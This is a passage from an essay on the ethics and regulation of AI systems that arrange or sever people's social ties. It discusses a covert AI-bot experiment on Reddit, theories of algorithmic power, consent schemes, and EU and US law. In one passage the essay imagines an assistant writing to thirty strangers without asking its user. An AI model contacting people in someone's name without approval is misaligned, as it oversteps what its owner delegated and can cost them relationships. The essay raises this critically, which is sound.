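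The researchers' first argument is the most interesting because the people who posted had invited persuasion. But they had invited it from other people, under rules that banned undisclosed bots. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so participants should hear about even low risks.

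The moderators also objected on behalf of the forum as a whole, writing, "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Even people who never saw the AI comments could lose that trust.

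This resembles the situation of a network-intervention bot, which also changes relationships among people who may never deal with it directly. Even if the bot asked every member and most consented, the group's rules might still forbid it. The forum's moderators could give permission. They had worked with researchers before and kept a list of those studies, but they say they would have declined this one.

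The argument that disclosure would ruin the study is also weaker for a planner than for a researcher. In a small test, Shirado and Christakis's tie-cutting bots still raised cooperation when players knew about them. A designer who wants to hide a bot would have to show that it works only if people don't know about it, and then explain why such a method is worth using.

The researcher in charge received a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its ethics committee had recommended changes to the plan beforehand but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. An official told Swissinfo that she was worried about data protection because users appeared to have been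 profiled. The ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

### When an assistant makes the contacts

AI assistants that act on their own could create ties without either person's consent. Someone might ask an assistant to help them meet people in their field, and it might write to thirty strangers without asking the user first. The strangers would not have agreed to be contacted either. If a stranger's assistant accepted on their behalf, the two people could become professional contacts before either had heard of the other.

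Whether an AI assistant acts as a social planner depends partly on how much its owner has delegated. An assistant that only answers invitations from a list its owner has approved is not making new relationships, but one that decides whom to approach or stop answering is acting as a planner for one person. It also speaks in that person's name, so its mistakes can lose the owner a friend.

A simple safeguard would be to let the assistant draft messages but leave the sending to its owner, at least when a message makes a first contact or ends an existing tie. The recipient also needs to know whether a human wrote to them. Otherwise they can't tell whether an acquaintance wants to meet or a program has predicted that the acquaintance might.

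### A useful power can still be illegitimate

Suppose the tenants of a large building vote to use a planner that suggests which neighbours might share tools and childcare. In the building next door, the landlord installs the same planner without telling anyone. Both planners make the same suggestions, and the tenants of both buildings benefit equally by helping each other more, but only the first group decided how its members would be brought together. The landlord could also change the planner's goal at any time, perhaps to keep apart the tenants most likely to organise a rent strike.

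In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. In his account, when a system stands between people, those who run it have power over its users. The system also affects how much power users have over each other, and over time it changes the wider social structures that grow out of their relationships.

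Lazar distinguishes power that sets the boundaries of a relationship from power that operates inside it. A law against harassment lets people deal with each other as they like within a limit, and they can still break it and risk the penalty. A platform that carries the relationship can make some actions impossible, so people can't choose to disobey. A planner has this second kind of power, because the people it never introduces to each other have no rule to break or protest against.

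Matchmakers and brokers have always shaped social ties, adapting their advice to the people in front of them, but each could deal with only a few. Laws and customs also shape these ties and reach nearly everyone, but they change slowly. Lazar argues that algorithmic systems combine the reach of laws and customs with the flexibility of matchmakers and brokers. A company can change how billions of people find each other because a single executive wants it to.

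Lazar considers power over people suspect from the start because it exposes them to wrongful interference, makes them unequal to whoever holds it, and keeps their society from fully governing itself. Such power can be acceptable, but only if it serves a justified end, follows a legitimate procedure, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* sums up these conditions as the use of power for the right purpose, in the right way and by the right people.

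The evidence on cooperation bears almost entirely on the purpose. If McKee and colleagues had raised cooperation to 100%, the purpose would be more attractive, but no one would have gained the authority to use their planner on a town. The landlord likewise fails on procedure and authority even if every tenant is better off.

Some restrictions on ties don't need the approval of the people they restrict. For example, Instagram doesn't need the consent of adults who prey on children to stop introducing them to more children. The New Mexico judge who limited such suggestions had authority from the law rather than from their consent, and Meta could appeal. If a company adopted the same limit voluntarily, it would serve the same purpose, and most people would probably accept that too. This reasoning is harder to extend to cooperation, because someone who doesn't do their share of a joint project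 has usually done nothing that would justify strangers in managing their friendships.

### The reply that someone already shapes these ties

The best answer to all of this is that companies already decide whom billions of people are likely to meet, mostly to keep them active. In Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, Aral says algorithms have "tremendous leverage" on employment. A platform that suggests people has to put someone at the top of the list. Removing the suggestions would also favor some users over others, because popular accounts would lose some of their advantage and new users would have more trouble finding anyone.

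People also hold power over one another in relationships that no software has arranged. In a reply to Lazar, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen notes that feminist thinkers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young had long argued that supposedly private relationships are political, because they constrain people's options from within. A worker whose only contacts are friends of a bullying supervisor might welcome a planner that introduced them to someone else.

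The reply refutes the view that leaving a platform alone is neutral. The choice on a platform is between goals, and helping people cooperate is not obviously a worse goal than getting them to click. Lazar also rejects eliminating these systems, partly because people gain too much from them to give them up.

But this reply doesn't show that any particular planner may go ahead. If LinkedIn lacks proper authority to control introductions, so does a cooperation planner that takes over that control. The reply is also weaker for groups that have no recommender. Habits and gossip shape ties in a village or a school class, but nobody there has the power to alter them all overnight, and introducing a planner would create that power. Existing recommenders also mostly suggest new contacts, so advising people to cut ties, which the successful laboratory systems relied on, would be a new power even on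 Facebook.

### Ways to give people control

The most direct way to give a planner authority is to let the group decide whether to have one and what to use it for. McKee and colleagues favour participatory and democratic methods, and say that affected communities should be able to withdraw from, steer or resist such systems. But it is hard to work out who speaks for the group. The volunteers who moderate r/ChangeMyView, for example, may not always want what its users want.

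Straub and Burton suggest citizen juries for experiments on social media. An organiser would pick users at random, pay them, and give them expert advice and an independent facilitator while they considered a proposal. Other users could try a small version first and say whether it felt intrusive or unfair. They could also help set a stopping rule, such as ending the trial if a certain number of people report distress. Straub and Burton want these methods to supplement ethics committees, which would still have the final say.

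A jury or a vote can approve a planner that some members hate, so individuals need protection as well. Opting in may not be the strongest protection it appears to be, because each tie involves two people. The table shows what happens in a group of sixteen, which has 120 possible pairs.

| Members who opt in | Pairs in which both opted in | Pairs in which at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 54 (45%) |
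| 8 | 28 (23%) | 92 (77%) |
| 12 | 66 (55%) | 114 (95%) |

If the planner may advise on a pair only when both people have opted in, it can do little until most of the group has joined. If one person's agreement is enough, a planner that half of the members have rejected can still advise on more than three quarters of the pairs. A compromise would require both people to opt in before the planner suggests a new tie or uses their records, but let anyone ask it for advice about ending a tie. This would protect people from unwanted introductions, but they could still lose a tie because the planner advised the other person to end it.

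Opting in also changes who takes part, and Zhu's data suggest that the keenest volunteers may be the hardest to match well.

McKee and colleagues propose an exit option, which lets people stop dealing with the planner later. This helps little if leaving the planner also means losing the group. An employee, for example, can't easily opt out of a planner that assigns everyone's project partners. Exit works best where people can still meet in other ways and the planner deletes its data on those who leave.

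Published rules let people see what they are agreeing to, but they don't reveal mistakes about a particular person. A system can make many such mistakes even if its records are mostly accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 people cooperate, and the system records each person's choice correctly 95% of the time. It will label 19 of the 20 defectors correctly and 4 of the 80 cooperators wrongly, so about one in six of the people it labels as defectors will have cooperated.

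An appeal could correct these errors and consider reasons a record leaves out, such as illness or retaliation against someone who defected first. But people can't appeal against advice they don't know about, so the planner would have to tell them before it advised anyone to drop them. Someone other than the planner's owner should hear the appeal and be able to stop the advice until the appeal is decided. Otherwise Dana could win her case after her neighbours had left. Straub and Burton would give independent panels a similar role in research, with authority to order corrections when participants complain.

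Each of these protections serves a different purpose, so a group that adopted only one would leave a gap. Community approval gives the planner authority, opt-in and exit protect people who disagree, and appeals help people the planner has assessed wrongly. The amount of protection needed depends on the stakes. A club that uses a planner to arrange tennis partners could probably manage with a show of hands and a way to leave.

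### European bans on manipulation and social scoring

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has no rule written for systems that rearrange social ties, but it bans two similar practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The changes to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would not loosen either ban.

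Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The law would probably allow a planner that openly recommends a tie and gives true reasons, even if many people follow its advice. A bot that pretends to be a colleague and invents a reason to avoid someone would be more likely to break the law. The law covers harm to "another person", so it could protect someone like Dana even though the planner deceived only her neighbours. The harm would still have to be significant, which might include losing one's only contacts in a new country but would not include losing a few cents in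 a game.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) fits a cooperation planner more closely. It applies to systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers private companies as well as governments.

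A planner that moved people according to their past cooperation would be evaluating social behaviour. McKee and colleagues' planner looked only at the latest round, so its designers could argue that it did not evaluate people over time. The designers of a planner with a long memory could not argue this, and whether their planner broke the law would depend on how it used the record. For example, a housing cooperative that used missed cleaning shifts to arrange future cleaning teams would be using the record in the same context, but using it to decide whose children should play together would move it to a different one.

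It is harder to judge whether a penalty is proportionate. In the laboratory game, a player with five neighbours who defects once saves $0.25 and withholds $0.50 from the others. Suppose three cooperating neighbours then leave for good, and the player goes back to cooperating. Each lost tie costs the player a net five cents a round, so the three together cost $1.50 over ten rounds. That is three times what the neighbours missed and six times what the player gained. This arithmetic shows how a planner that never restores a lost tie can turn one lapse into a heavy penalty, though a court would not decide a case by it. The trained planner's early leniency would therefore be useful for legal reasons too.

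The Act also classes systems as high-risk if they allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or if they monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work. A planner that chose project partners from a record of who had helped whom could well qualify. Its makers would then have to manage its risks and allow for human oversight, and an employer would have to inform workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone them, so employers need to check the current date.

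The Act also requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The 2024 timetable set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement, which would rule out most commercial uses of hidden bots that intervene in social networks. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it probably would not cover the laboratory experiments.

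### European rules for recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) regulates recommenders, which it defines as automated systems that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. This definition almost certainly covers systems that suggest profiles. Under Article 27, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria behind their suggestions, why some criteria matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. Small companies are exempt, and a planner that only a firm's own staff could use would not normally count as an online platform.

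Article 38 places a further duty on very large platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests, reliability or behaviour.

This would be awkward for a cooperation planner, which works by evaluating behaviour. For users who chose the other version, it could suggest people at random or by some criterion that isn't personal. This might reduce cooperation, which fell under McKee and colleagues' random planner and rose under their trained one. The law gives users this choice even though it would also affect everyone else, since the planner could no longer use the records of those who switched to decide who should meet them.

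Very large platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover fundamental rights, public debate, the protection of minors and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, and how recommenders contribute to these risks. The Act does not list a decline in cooperation as a risk, but a platform that planned to advise millions of people to drop their friends would probably have to assess loneliness as a risk to well-being. If a platform finds serious risks, it must reduce them, for instance by changing the recommender. Breaches of the Act can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

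The Act gives users a right to complain when a platform removes their posts, suspends their account or hides their content for breaking its rules, but no similar right when a recommender merely ranks them low. Someone who stops appearing in other people's suggestions may therefore learn the general criteria from the platform's terms, but never find out that those criteria counted against them.

### The patchwork in the United States

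Congress has not passed a general equivalent of these rules. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law that long predates recommenders. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that promised neutral suggestions and secretly isolated some users could be liable for deception. If the company made no false promise, the Commission would have to show substantial injury, and the loss of possible acquaintances is hard to measure.

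Some US state laws resemble parts of the European ones but are narrower. Texas has banned government bodies from social scoring since January 2026. It also forbids building or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime, but this would not cover a planner that only gave manipulative advice about friends. California bars people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into buying something or to influence their vote, but the ban would not cover using one to break up a friendship. The New Mexico order against Meta directly restricts suggested ties, but it binds only that company and protects only minors.

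American rules on human research contain the protections that critics of Facebook and LinkedIn wanted. Researchers must normally obtain informed consent, and an ethics board can waive it only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. But these rules mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Unlike most states, Maryland extends them to all research on people in the state. A company that tested a planner on its own users with its own money would usually need no permission beyond what it had written into its terms of service.
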